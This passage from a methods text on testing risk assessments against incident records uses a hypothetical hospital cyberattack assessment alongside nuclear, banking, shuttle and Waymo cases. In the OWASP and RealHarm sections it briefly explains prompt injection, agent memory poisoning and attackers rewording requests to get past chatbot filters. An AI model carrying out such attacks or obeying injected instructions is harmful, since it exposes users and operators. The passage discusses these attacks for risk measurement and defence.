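The nearest equivalent for AI is a site launched in April 2025 by MITRE, the nonprofit behind the catalogue of attack methods that SaferAI used. Companies can use it to report in confidence that someone has tampered with a model, fed it harmful data or cloned a voice, according to *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. Li and colleagues hope that a confidential collection will be more representative than the public ones. Outsiders could check this only if MITRE published at least anonymous incident counts and the number of companies taking part.

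Confidentiality helps when people know about an incident but are afraid to report it. A pilot usually knows that another aircraft came too close, but a hospital that has been hacked seldom knows whether the attackers used a language model. The model's developer may have logs of a user asking for help with an attack but not know whether the attack happened. An independent body that received confidential reports from both hospitals and developers could match them by date and method of attack, and fill in some of the "unknown" entries in the column for AI's role.

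## Backtesting the assessment against the incident record

A *backtest* compares an assessment with events that weren't used to make it, as if it had been written before they happened. The hospital assessors can't backtest their $96 million estimate yet, because the developer hasn't released the model, but they can backtest an earlier assessment. Suppose they used the same method at the end of 2024 to assess the developer's previous model, and now have a record of successful attacks on hospitals in 2025. If the earlier assessment matches that record poorly, the new one deserves less trust.

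### Setting up the test

The assessors first choose a cut-off date, here 31 December 2024. They test the assessment as it read on that day, using only attacks that happened afterwards. Some attacks are reported months later, so the assessors also set a closing date for reports, such as the end of June 2026.

If no assessment survives from before the cut-off, evaluators have to reconstruct one from what people knew then, and the result is much weaker evidence. Someone who remembers that fake emails caused most of the trouble in 2025 will tend to rate them as a high risk in a reconstructed forecast, without meaning to cheat. A language model has the same problem if its training data include material from after the cut-off. Predictions fixed before release avoid this problem.

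Splitting data at random can also leak test answers into the training data. Tang and colleagues randomly split RiskLens's 50,000 product-incident pairs, which covered only 346 incidents. Each incident appeared in about 145 pairs on average, so nearly every incident in the test set was almost certainly in the training set too. Their separate test on products from the following twenty months was less prone to this leakage because it divided the products by date.

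Next, the assessors write down how they will match attacks to scenarios. A gang might bribe an employee for a password, which could count as a bribe or as a stolen password. A rule such as "classify by the gang's first step" settles this before anyone knows which answer would make the assessment look more accurate. Two people who did not write the assessment then each match all the attacks independently.

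The assessors also need a baseline, a simple forecast that anyone could have made at the cut-off. The obvious one is that 2025 will look like 2024, and months of modelling should produce a more accurate forecast than that. Finally, they fix the scoring rule before seeing the results, because afterwards they could choose one under which the assessment scores better than the baseline.

Here are the invented results:

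| How the gang got in | Attacks predicted | Attacks recorded | Damage predicted | Damage recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen passwords | 10 | 4 | $40 million | $17 million |
| Fake emails | 4 | 9 | $16 million | $34 million |
| Software flaws | 3 | 3 | $12 million | $11 million |
| A shared supplier | 0.5 | 0 | $8 million | $0 |
| Bribed employees | 1 | 1 | $4 million | $3 million |
| Anything else | Not listed | 3 | Not listed | $9 million |

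The assessors' predicted totals of 18.5 attacks and $80 million of damage were close to the recorded 20 attacks and $74 million. However, the two largest predictions were both wrong by a factor of more than two, which comparing only the totals would not reveal.

### Coverage: did the assessment list what happened?

Of the 20 recorded attacks, 17 fit one of the five scenarios, so the assessment's coverage is 85%. With so few attacks, the method's true coverage could be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. The score also means little unless it is compared with the coverage of a list copied from the 2024 attack reports. If the copied list would have matched 18 of the 20 attacks, its coverage would have been slightly better than the assessment's.

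Vague lists do well on this test. A scenario called "criminals misuse AI" would cover every attack and help no hospital prepare for one.

Safety researchers in Finland ran coverage tests on industrial hazard studies in the 1980s. In a 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Suokas checked two methods against actual accidents. One was the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through a plant section by section and considers what would happen if, for example, the flow stopped or the pressure rose. Both methods found a lot that was useful for preventing accidents but missed some causes. Suokas attributed this partly to analysts searching by rules of thumb instead of a procedure that covers every case.

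Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from a data bank. For each contributing factor, they judged whether HAZOP and three other methods would have identified it. The overall score was 0.55 out of 1, with 0.66 for physical equipment, 0.49 for human actions and 0.33 for management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misreadings of the state of the plant were the hardest to find.

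These scores may well be too high, because the evaluators already knew what had gone wrong when they judged whether a study would have caught it. Once they know that a mechanic left a valve closed, it's easy to believe that any competent team would have thought of that valve. The pattern of the scores is probably more trustworthy than their absolute levels. It suggests that the hospital assessors should look harder for problems like a manager who keeps postponing the backup test, because their scenarios describe what gangs do to computers and leave such problems out.

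In later Finnish work, *QUASA* has reviewers use a checklist to find deficiencies in how a team carried out its safety analysis. It also describes a test in which several reviewers independently judged the same analysis, but agreement among them wouldn't show that the analysis had caught the hazards that mattered.

The hospital assessors can limit hindsight bias by giving the people who match the attacks both the assessment's list of scenarios and the rival's, without telling them which is which. If a scenario fits an attack only after generous reinterpretation, the attack counts as a miss. Hindsight will still make some matches look obvious, but it should favour both lists about equally.

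Few researchers have published a backtest like this for AI. The largest, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), uses documents written for investors. Companies listed in the United States must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be held liable for misleading statements. The researchers found 1,901 AI incidents involving companies that had filed such disclosures both before and after the incident. They sorted incidents and disclosures into the same 24 types of risk, mostly with language models, and checked whether each company had disclosed the matching type before the incident began.

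In 45% of cases, the company had already disclosed that type of risk in an earlier filing. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that its parent company, Alphabet, had disclosed. In the same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%, and Alphabet had not disclosed that type of risk. Across all companies, earlier filings covered 62% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 1% of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power.

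Because the filings existed before the incidents, hindsight could affect how they were matched to incidents but not what they contained. Two people checked 94 of the matches and agreed that the filing described the harm in 89, but almost half of those relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure, either before or after, also depended on how broad the categories were. It was half with 24 categories, 42% with seven broader ones, and 26% if any mention of any AI harm counted.

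Allmendinger and colleagues also compared their result with chance by shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year 1,000 times. Overall coverage stayed at 45%, which was almost guaranteed because shuffling changes neither the filings nor the mix of incidents at each company. But in the shuffled data, the filings covered 54% of system failures and 29% of harms to society. Differences in which companies cause harms to society therefore don't fully explain why the actual filings covered almost none of them. This comparison can't show whether the filings were any better than a simple alternative, such as a list of the previous year's most common incident types.

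The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies may have become better at anticipating harm, or they may just be listing more risks. Something like the latter happened with cybersecurity. Earlier studies, which Allmendinger and colleagues cite, found that companies' cybersecurity disclosures were associated with later breaches. The link weakened after regulators issued guidance in 2011, which led companies to disclose the risk regardless of how exposed they were.

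The companies may also have known about the risks they left out. A company might know that its search engine can ruin a news site and reasonably think that its shareholders won't lose money over it. A safety assessment should cover harm to others whether or not shareholders lose money, so the same test would be fairer for the assessments that AI developers now publish.

### Ranking: did the worst-rated scenarios do the most harm?

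An assessment can list the right scenarios and still direct attention to the wrong ones. To test this, the assessors rank the five scenarios by predicted damage and again by recorded damage. *Spearman's rank correlation* measures how well the two orders agree:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a scenario's two ranks and n is the number of scenarios. The result is 1 for identical orders, 0 for no relationship and −1 for reversed orders.

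In the hospital example, stolen passwords and fake emails swap places at the top, and the supplier and bribed employees swap at the bottom. The sum of the squared differences is 4, and ρ is 0.8. This is less impressive than it sounds because five scenarios have only 120 possible orders, and eight of them give a ρ of at least 0.8. A random ranking would therefore have a 6.7% chance of scoring at least as well.

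One large loss can also change the result. If a single attack through a supplier had cost $40 million, that scenario would have moved from last place to first and ρ would have dropped to 0.3. The recorded damage may also be unreliable. At the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe, participants warned that damage estimates vary widely between sources, which makes backtesting hard even where relevant data exist. If sources disagree about what the email attacks cost, the assessors should check whether the order stays the same with each set of figures.

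OWASP, an organisation of software security practitioners, publishes a list of the ten most important security risks in applications built on language models. About 29 practitioners scored 20 candidates for the 2026 list. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026), who help lead the project, compared the practitioners' ranking with 6,639 labelled incidents, mostly from public databases of software flaws.

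The practitioners' ranking agreed only weakly with the ranking from the incident record. Weighted kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement could have been due to chance. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, was first in the practitioners' ranking but twelfth in the incident record. Misinformation was thirteenth for the practitioners and second in the incident record.

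The practitioners may judge risk well even though their ranking differs from the incident ranking. The incident ranking measures how often each threat occurs, while the practitioners scored importance, which presumably includes how severe it is. Developers also defend heavily against prompt injection, which may be why successful attacks seldom appear in the databases. The practitioners ranked the poisoning of an AI agent's long-term memory fourth, while it ranked sixteenth by incidents, but the threat is so new that few incidents would be on record even if the practitioners were right.

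The incident ranking has its own problems. Language models sorted the incidents into categories, and for one category only 13% of their labels were correct. A deepfake video that spreads political lies could reasonably go into any of three categories, so the rank of each depends on where the models put such cases. Lambros and Wilson corrected for measured errors, but no correction can settle cases that human reviewers also found hard to classify. They call the practitioners' ranking robust because, when four language models relabelled a sample of the incidents, the results gave no reason to change the incident ranking. Three of the four had also helped to sort the incidents originally, so this is limited evidence that the incident ranking doesn't depend on the choice of model, and it is no evidence that the practitioners are right.

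*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) makes a looser comparison, of how much attention different risks get. It uses 64,116 risk sections from the descriptions that developers attach to AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face. About 85% of the sections had no real content, usually because the developer had left the template unchanged. The rest mentioned risks 37,401 times. The paper compares these mentions with a collection of risks from academic and industry frameworks, and with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

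Malicious use made up 22% of the incidents but only 4% of developers' mentions and 17% of the risks in the frameworks. Social, economic and environmental harms made up 4% of the incidents, under 2% of the entries in the developers' catalogue and 18% of the framework risks. The gap on malicious use plausibly reflects a blind spot, since a developer testing a model in a laboratory won't see what fraudsters do with it. But this comparison wasn't a backtest, because many of the incidents came before the developers' descriptions and a risk's share of mentions isn't an estimate of its probability. News coverage also favours frauds over slow changes in working conditions.

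### Frequency: do the counts fit?

When incidents occur independently and at a steady rate, their number follows the *Poisson distribution*. If the expected number is λ, the probability of exactly k incidents is

P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

The assessors predicted 4 attacks through fake emails, and the record has 9. If 4 was the right expectation, the probability of 9 or more is 2.1%. They predicted 10 attacks through stolen passwords, and the record has 4. If 10 was the right expectation, the probability of 4 or fewer is 2.9%. A two-sided 5% test rejects a prediction when this probability is below 2.5%, so the email prediction fails and the password prediction narrowly passes.

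If the record captures only 40% of attacks, the password prediction looks even better, because the assessors should expect 4 of the 10 predicted attacks to be on record, and they found 4. But they can't apply the capture rate only where it helps. At 40%, their 4 predicted email attacks should have produced about 1.6 entries, and the probability of 9 or more is about one in 22,000. To avoid picking a rate that favors their predictions, they should estimate it from other data before the test, and state in advance whether they think it differs between passwords and emails.

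Real attacks also come in clusters, because a gang that finds a working trick will try it on several hospitals. Clustering makes extreme counts more common. The Poisson distribution assumes that the variance of the yearly count equals its average. If the variance is three times the average, the probability of 9 or more email attacks rises from 2.1% to about 10% (using the negative binomial distribution, a common choice for clustered counts), which is high enough for the email prediction to pass.

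Testing more counts makes a false alarm more likely. If the assessors test five independent scenarios at the 5% level and all five predictions are correct, there is still a 23% chance that at least one fails. They can use a stricter threshold for each scenario, or choose in advance the one or two counts that matter most to the decision.

Evaluators can compare the assessment with a rival forecast by the probability each gave to what happened. Suppose gangs got in through fake emails 7 times in 2024, so the rival forecast predicted 7 for 2025, while the assessment predicted 4. If 9 such intrusions occurred, the rival did better, because it gave that count a probability of 10% and the assessment gave it 1.3%. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities across all the scenarios gives each forecast a single score.

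*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) includes forecasts that others could score in this way. It fitted three statistical models to the same record of deepfake incidents, and they projected averages of 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month for the next 12 months. That is roughly 31, 106 or 197 over the year, so even a rough count should rule out at least one of the forecasts. The 95% intervals of the lowest and highest forecasts, 0 to 6 and 12 to 21 a month, don't overlap. Each interval accounts for uncertainty within its model but not for the possibility that the model is the wrong kind, which matters more here.

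Other forecasts are harder to refute. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) used data from the OECD's monitor up to October 2024, when the highest monthly total had been 844. It forecast that the total could pass 2,500 a month by 2030 in the worst case, or fall below the 2024 level with strong regulation in the best case. Almost any count would fit that range, and people could disagree about whether regulation had been strong. A scorer would also have to check exactly what the forecast counted. When Mengesha and colleagues looked at the monitor, it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so including hazards raised the total by 58%.

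### Tests too weak to find an error

Passing a frequency test is only weak evidence that a prediction is accurate if a bad prediction would probably have passed too. A test's *power* is its chance of detecting an error of a given size.

If assessors expect a scenario to occur 0.1 times a year but the true rate is once a year, a test on one year of data would miss this tenfold error about three times out of four. Even if their prediction were right, there would be a 9.5% chance of at least one incident in a year, so a single incident is not enough to reject it at the 5% level. Two would be enough, since the chance of two or more is only 0.5%, but at the true rate, two or more incidents occur in only 26% of years. With three years of data, the test would detect the error 80% of the time.

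Predictions of common events are far easier to test. If the assessors predict 24 successful attacks a year and the true rate is 48, a year of complete records has about a 99% chance of revealing the error. If only a third of attacks are recorded, the comparison is between 8 expected records and 16, and the chance of detecting the error drops to 73%. The test is nearly useless for the national hospital shutdown. If the assessors put the chance at one in a thousand a year and it were really one in 20, there would still be only a 40% chance of seeing even one shutdown in ten years.

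Assessors should calculate the test's power before running it and report it with the result. If the test had only a 26% chance of detecting a tenfold error, a pass is a much weaker endorsement of the prediction than it would seem without that figure.

### Why banks can test their models

Banks, by contrast, get a new result every trading day. A bank's *value at risk* is the loss that its model predicts it will exceed on only 1% of days. In 1996, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, introduced rules that have banks count their *exceptions*, the days when the loss was larger than this, over 250 trading days. A correct model will have 2.5 exceptions on average.

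The committee divided the possible results into three zones. The table shows how likely each zone is for a correct model and for two models that understate the risk, assuming exceptions occur independently.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | True rate 1% (correct) | True rate 2% | True rate 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 89% | 44% | 3% |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 11% | 53% | 43% |
| Red | 10 or more | Under 0.1% | 3% | 54% |

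In the green zone the supervisor does nothing. In the yellow zone the bank normally has to hold more capital, and in the red zone the supervisor presumes that the model is faulty. The yellow zone exists because 250 days are not enough to distinguish a good model from a fairly bad one. A model with twice the permitted rate of exceptions has a 44% chance of being placed in the green zone.

The economist Paul Kupiec proposed a related test in 1995. If there are x exceptions in n days and the model's stated rate is p, the test statistic is

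LR = 2 ln { [(x/n)ˣ (1 − x/n)ⁿ⁻ˣ] / [pˣ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ] }

The likelihood-ratio test compares how well the observed rate and the stated rate explain the data. A value above 3.84 rejects the model at the 5% level. Over 250 days at a stated rate of 1%, seven exceptions give a value of 5.5, so the model fails, while six give 3.6, so it passes. A model with no exceptions also fails, with a value of 5.0, because its loss figures are probably too high. The Basel zones don't penalize that error, since supervisors worry less about a bank that is too cautious.

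Neither test depends on when the exceptions occur, so four in one week would pass both, even though they suggest that the model reacts too slowly to a crisis.

The hospital assessors get one total a year, so collecting 250 would take 250 years. They can get more results by predicting something more frequent, such as the number of attempted break-ins each week. But weekly counts are not independent, and predicting them well wouldn't show that the assessors can predict a national shutdown.

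Banks ran into the same difficulty when they tried to model rare losses. The Basel Committee once let them use their own models for losses from fraud, computer failures and similar events. Those models had to estimate the loss that a bank would exceed in only one year in a thousand, the same probability as the assessors' national shutdown. No bank could test such an estimate by counting the years in which its losses exceeded it. The committee found the models too complex and too hard to compare, and its 2017 reforms replaced them with a standard formula.

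### Replaying old crashes with new software

An incident record can also be used to test a system directly, by placing it in reconstructions of past accidents. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) did this with fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo ran its taxi service. According to Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021), the team left out crashes unlike any that Waymo's cars would face, such as those outside the conditions in which the cars drove. Axios' *Waymo study* (2021) reports 72 reconstructed crashes.

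The team ran 91 simulations, each replacing one human driver with Waymo's software. In 52, the software replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 9to5Google reports that it avoided every crash. In the other 39, it had to respond to someone else's mistake. It avoided 82% of those crashes (about 32), made 10% less severe (about 4) and made no difference in 8% (about 3), according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Waymo suggests its self driving cars could have prevented fatal crashes*. In the three where it made no difference, another vehicle hit the car it was driving from behind.

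The perfect score in the first group is weaker evidence of the software's skill than it seems. Many of the human drivers had presumably been speeding or had run a red light, and software that obeys traffic laws won't start those crashes. A sober, careful human would have avoided many of them too. A later study, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, added a suitable baseline by comparing the software with a model of how human drivers respond.

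A replay can't include accidents that only the new system would cause. In October 2023 a driverless taxi from another company, Cruise, hit a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path, and then dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars. Replaying ten years of human crashes in Chandler would probably not have revealed that a driverless car might drag someone while pulling over.

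Waymo's replay matters less now that its cars have a long record on real roads. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that over the first 7.1 million driverless miles, their rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80% below the human benchmark, and their rate of police-reported crashes was 55% below it. At 56.7 million miles, researchers could divide the crashes into eleven types, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Insurance claims provide a separate record. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, injury claims were 92% below those for human drivers, and 90% below those for drivers of new cars with modern safety equipment.

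By March 2026, Waymo's cars had covered about 220 million miles. Waymo calculated that they had been in 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have been, a difference of 47 crashes. That implies about 3 such crashes, compared with 50 expected for human drivers, a gap far too large to be chance. By the end of June, Waymo put the reduction at 82% for all injury crashes and 93% for those involving pedestrians.

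The road record supports the replay's general conclusion, but it is still too small to test the replay's claim about fatal crashes. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 270 million miles. With an expected count that low, nobody could tell a 60% reduction from a 90% reduction.

In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected harmful chatbot conversations from public incident reports, tested whether commercial filters would have stopped them, and found a significant gap in protection. The hospital assessors could test their claim about safeguards in the same way, by running recorded requests for hacking help through the new model's filters. They would need requests that had not been used to train the filters. Even then, a fixed set of old requests would not include the new wording that attackers would try after being blocked.

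### Models tested on their own sources

Testing a model on the same incidents used to build it proves very little. If the hospital assessors set their email prediction to 9 after seeing the 2025 record, the prediction would match that record perfectly. Few people would do this so crudely, but the incidents used for testing can also influence a model in less visible ways.

Several lists of AI harms were built partly from the databases that someone might use to test them. Li and colleagues describe one team that developed a list of privacy harms from 321 incidents in the AIAAIC Repository, and another that worked with about 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database. We should expect such lists to cover those incidents well even if they are poor at anticipating new harms. The OWASP ranking now has this problem too, because incident data make up a quarter of the score for seven of the ten risks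 in the 2026 list. (The other three depend on the practitioners' vote alone.) Testing that list against the same 6,639 incidents would make it look better than the practitioners' vote alone, even if it were no better.

Fumagalli, Nicoletti and colleagues (2026), in *News-Informed Probabilistic Models for AI Risk Analysis*, built a model whose probabilities come from news reports of AI incidents. They validated it by building a working prototype and checking it against seven requirements, such as whether users can trace how one hazard leads to another. None of the requirements was that the model agree with later incidents. The model might be convenient for exploring past news, but its probabilities partly reflect what journalists choose to cover.

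*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) ranked types of harm using incidents from the AIAAIC Repository and found that political and physical harms needed attention most urgently. The ranking changed little when the researchers added errors to the data or varied the number of incidents. These checks are useful, but they only test whether the ranking is stable. To test whether it is right, the researchers could rank the harms using incidents up to 2024 and compare that ranking with the incidents from 2025.

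The same remedy works for SaferAI's models of cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues based their no-AI estimates largely on past incidents, so they should fit the past. Later attacks would be a fair test, except that criminals now use AI, and databases of software flaws typically don't record whether AI was involved.

Even a clean test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. If the assessors' method fails on the 2025 attacks and they adjust it and try again, they gradually fit it to those attacks. If ten useless adjustments each have an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The assessors should report every version they tried and test only their final choice on the 2026 attacks.

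No published test seems to have compared the probabilities in an AI risk assessment with the harm that followed yet. Developers could start with their own old reports. But nobody can check a rating such as Anthropic's "very low" against an incident count until the company says how many incidents would be too many for that rating.

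## Learning from near misses and from very few accidents

National hospital shutdowns are too rare for analysts to test a risk estimate by counting them, but parts of one can happen much more often. For example, a gang might break into a software supplier and reach the system that sends updates to hospitals before an engineer notices a strange login and locks the gang out. This would be a *near miss*, an event that could have caused the harm but did not. It would also be a *precursor*, a near miss or partial failure that forms a known part of an accident scenario. Analysts can partly check the risk by estimating how close each precursor came to an accident.

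### A storm at a nuclear plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has analysed precursors for more than four decades. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the procedure. Screeners discard about 85% of the reports that plants file about failures and unplanned shutdowns. For the rest, analysts enter what went wrong into a computer model of the plant and calculate the chance that the event would have led to core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats. An event normally counts as a precursor if this chance is at least one in a million, and as a "significant" one if it is at least one in a thousand.

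On 10 August 2020, a windstorm damaged all six lines supplying outside power to the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa. A reactor's fuel gives off heat even after shutdown, so the plant still needed electricity for cooling, and its two emergency diesel generators started. Debris then clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling water supply, but operators bypassed the strainer. Outside power returned after about 25 hours, and the core was unharmed.

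The NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021) assigned a probability of 1 to the failures that had happened, which were the loss of outside power, the clogged strainer, and the failure to restore outside power within 12 hours. It still gave equipment that had worked a chance of failing, since a generator that ran well that night might not have. It then added up the probabilities of every combination of further failures that would have damaged the core. In the most likely combination, which made up about 35% of the total, both generators and two backup cooling systems failed, and nobody restored power within half an hour.

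The analysts estimated the chance of core damage at about 0.08%, with a 90% range from 0.01% to 0.2%. Much of the uncertainty came from the plant's portable pumps and generators. Good data on their reliability didn't exist, so the analysts assumed they would fail three times as often as permanent equipment. Without any portable equipment, the chance of core damage would have been nearly ten times as high, at 0.78%. If staff were five times as likely to make mistakes when using the portable equipment, the chance would have been 0.19%.

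### Comparing precursors with the plants' own estimates

To compare precursors with a risk assessment, NRC analysts add up the precursors' probabilities of core damage for a year and divide by the reactor-years of operation. According to the NRC's *Status Report on Accident Sequence Precursor Program and Related Initiatives* (1998), this index averaged 1.3 in 100,000 from 1992 to 1997. The average yearly chance of core damage in the plants' own assessments was 6.2 in 100,000, almost five times as high. The precursors were therefore no evidence that the plants had underestimated their risk.

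NRC staff warned that this was not enough to verify the plants' figures. Their models left out some kinds of accident, which lowers the index, and could count the same risk twice, which raises it. The index also fell from 3 in 100,000 in 1994 to 0.06 in 100,000 in 1997. The NRC gave a single mishap at the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas a 0.3% chance of core damage, which, averaged over the roughly 100 reactors in operation, would account for nearly all of the 1994 figure. Similarly, in the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), two of the 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024 account for about 65% of the total risk. A few years without a serious precursor may therefore just be luck, as may a few years without an accident.

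The comparison is also somewhat circular because the same mistakes can appear in both sets of models. The NRC's plant models resemble the plants' own, and one aim of the programme is to make them more alike.

The individual precursors were a better test of the plants' risk assessments than the total. About 15% of those from 1994 to 1996 involved an initial failure or a condition that the assessments had not specifically included. In 1997, three out of five did, including one in which low water in a tank ruined two emergency pumps. Analysts can find such gaps without an accident, or even a correct probability.

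### The Reactor Safety Study and its review

The precursor programme grew out of a dispute over the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the first thorough attempt to calculate the risk of reactor accidents. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed about 60 people for three years. They drew *event trees*, which trace what could follow an initial failure, and *fault trees*, which work backwards from a failed system to its possible causes. The study put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. It gave the uncertainty in its probabilities as a factor of five in either direction, which means a range from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000. It also estimated that, with 100 reactors operating, an accident that killed 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteorite strike that killed as many.

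The NRC then asked a committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain that it had understated its uncertainty. Rasmussen's team had too little data, used some wrong statistical methods, and had no adequate way to account for *common-cause failures*, in which one event disables several safeguards. Other choices probably made the risk look too high. For instance, the team did not allow for operators improvising, as operators at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had done during a serious fire.

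The committee supported the method itself and wanted the NRC to use it more, at least where there were enough data. It was much more critical of the presentation. The calculations were so hard to follow that outsiders could barely review them, and the widely read summary didn't stress the uncertainty enough. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate.

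Some of the study's defenders agreed that it had understated its uncertainty. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study had most likely overestimated the risk by a factor of 12, but also that its error range was too narrow by a factor of 13.

In March 1979, six months after the Lewis report, about half the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Assuming American reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years by then, the study's main estimate implied a 2.5% chance of at least one core melt, and the top of its range implied 12%. The accident was therefore evidence against the estimate but did not disprove it.

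The study had done better at identifying the kind of accident to expect. It had found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human errors contributed much of the risk, and the Lewis committee had complained that the NRC's priorities didn't reflect this. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open after a routine disturbance and leaked cooling water, and the operators made things worse by cutting back the emergency supply.

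There had also been precursors. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in Ohio, a plant of similar design. The NRC later estimated that this had a one in a thousand chance of causing core damage. It put the chance at 40% for the Browns Ferry fire of 1975 and 30% for an instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California in 1978. Those two probabilities add up to 0.7 expected core melts, while the study's main figure would have predicted about 0.025 for the same period. The NRC calculated these probabilities only after Three Mile Island, so hindsight may have raised them. But the Lewis committee had recommended this kind of analysis before the accident.

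### Three, five or ten core melts

After Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, people could compare predictions with a longer record, but they disagree about what belongs in it.

| What to count | Core melts | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima as one accident each | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| The same, with Fukushima's three melted reactors counted separately | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
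| All known core melts, including those at experimental reactors | 10 | 19,000 | 1 in 1,900 |

The first row follows the World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, which represents the industry's view. The last row comes from Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?*, which explains why that row overstates the present danger. Most of the ten core melts happened in the industry's early years, many at research reactors, and operators and regulators have since learned from them.

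At one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, we would expect one in the whole period. The chance of three or more, the count if Fukushima is one event, would be 8%, which is too high to reject the estimate by the usual 5% standard. The chance would fall to 0.4% for five or more, the count if Fukushima is three events, and we would reject the estimate. Counting all three reactors is right for estimating how often cores melt, but it is wrong for this test, which assumes independent events, because one tsunami caused all three meltdowns.

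The choice of reactors matters just as much. Rasmussen's team assessed American water-cooled plants, but Chernobyl was a Soviet design without a full containment building. American plants have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years with one core melt. At the study's estimated rate, the expected number of melts would be 0.2 and the chance of at least one would be 18%, so the American record alone doesn't refute the estimate either.

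Researchers who studied the cost of accidents found a bigger discrepancy. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compared simulated damage with 99 nuclear events from 1952 to 2009. Events costing more than a billion dollars were about 100 times as frequent as the simulations implied. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that almost all studies have found that the industry's method dramatically underestimates risk. It also criticizes the International Atomic Energy Agency for not publishing a historical database of rated events, so researchers have to assemble their own.

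The worldwide accident record is hard to reconcile with an average of one in 20,000 across all reactors that have ever run. It is much weaker evidence about any one plant today, because operators changed their plants after each accident. People assessing AI risk will have the same trouble deciding whether an incident with an old model is evidence about a new one.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put it nearer one in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman reported both estimates in an appendix to the 1986 report on the *Challenger* disaster. *Challenger* broke up on the programme's 25th flight. The chance of a loss within 25 flights was 22% by the engineers' estimate and 0.025% by the managers', so even a single accident was strong evidence against the managers' estimate.

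They had also misread the near misses. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, in one case a third of the way through. Some at NASA described this as a safety factor of three, since the seal could have lost three times as much. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all. The erosion showed that nobody fully understood the seals, so there was no reason to expect it to stop at a third next time.

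NASA then adopted more formal assessments. One for the 1989 launch of the Galileo probe put the risk at one in 78 per flight, and another in 1995 put it at one in 145. In 2003 *Columbia* broke up on the 113th flight, after insulating foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing. Foam had broken off on many earlier flights, and managers had begun to treat this as a maintenance problem. By the programme's end in 2011 there had been two losses in 135 flights, or one in 68. Both assessments were within about a factor of two of that rate, but two losses are compatible with a true risk anywhere from one in 560 to one in 19. That range excludes the managers' figure but includes both assessments, so the flight record doesn't show which of the two was more accurate.

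Near the end of the shuttle programme, NASA analysts applied what they had learned to the earlier flights. They put the risk at about one in ten for each early flight and about one in 90 for each of the last ones. If one in ten is right, the shuttle had only an 8% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely. Either NASA was lucky or the retrospective estimate is somewhat too high. In both cases, the 24 successes were much weaker evidence of safety than the managers thought.

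### Updating an estimate on one or two events

Assessors who already have an estimate need a rule for how far a few events should move it. A common choice for yearly rates is a *gamma prior*, which represents the initial belief as if it were past data. The assessors choose a shape a, which acts like a number of events already seen, and an amount of experience b. After k events in t further years, the new average is

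(a + k) / (b + t)

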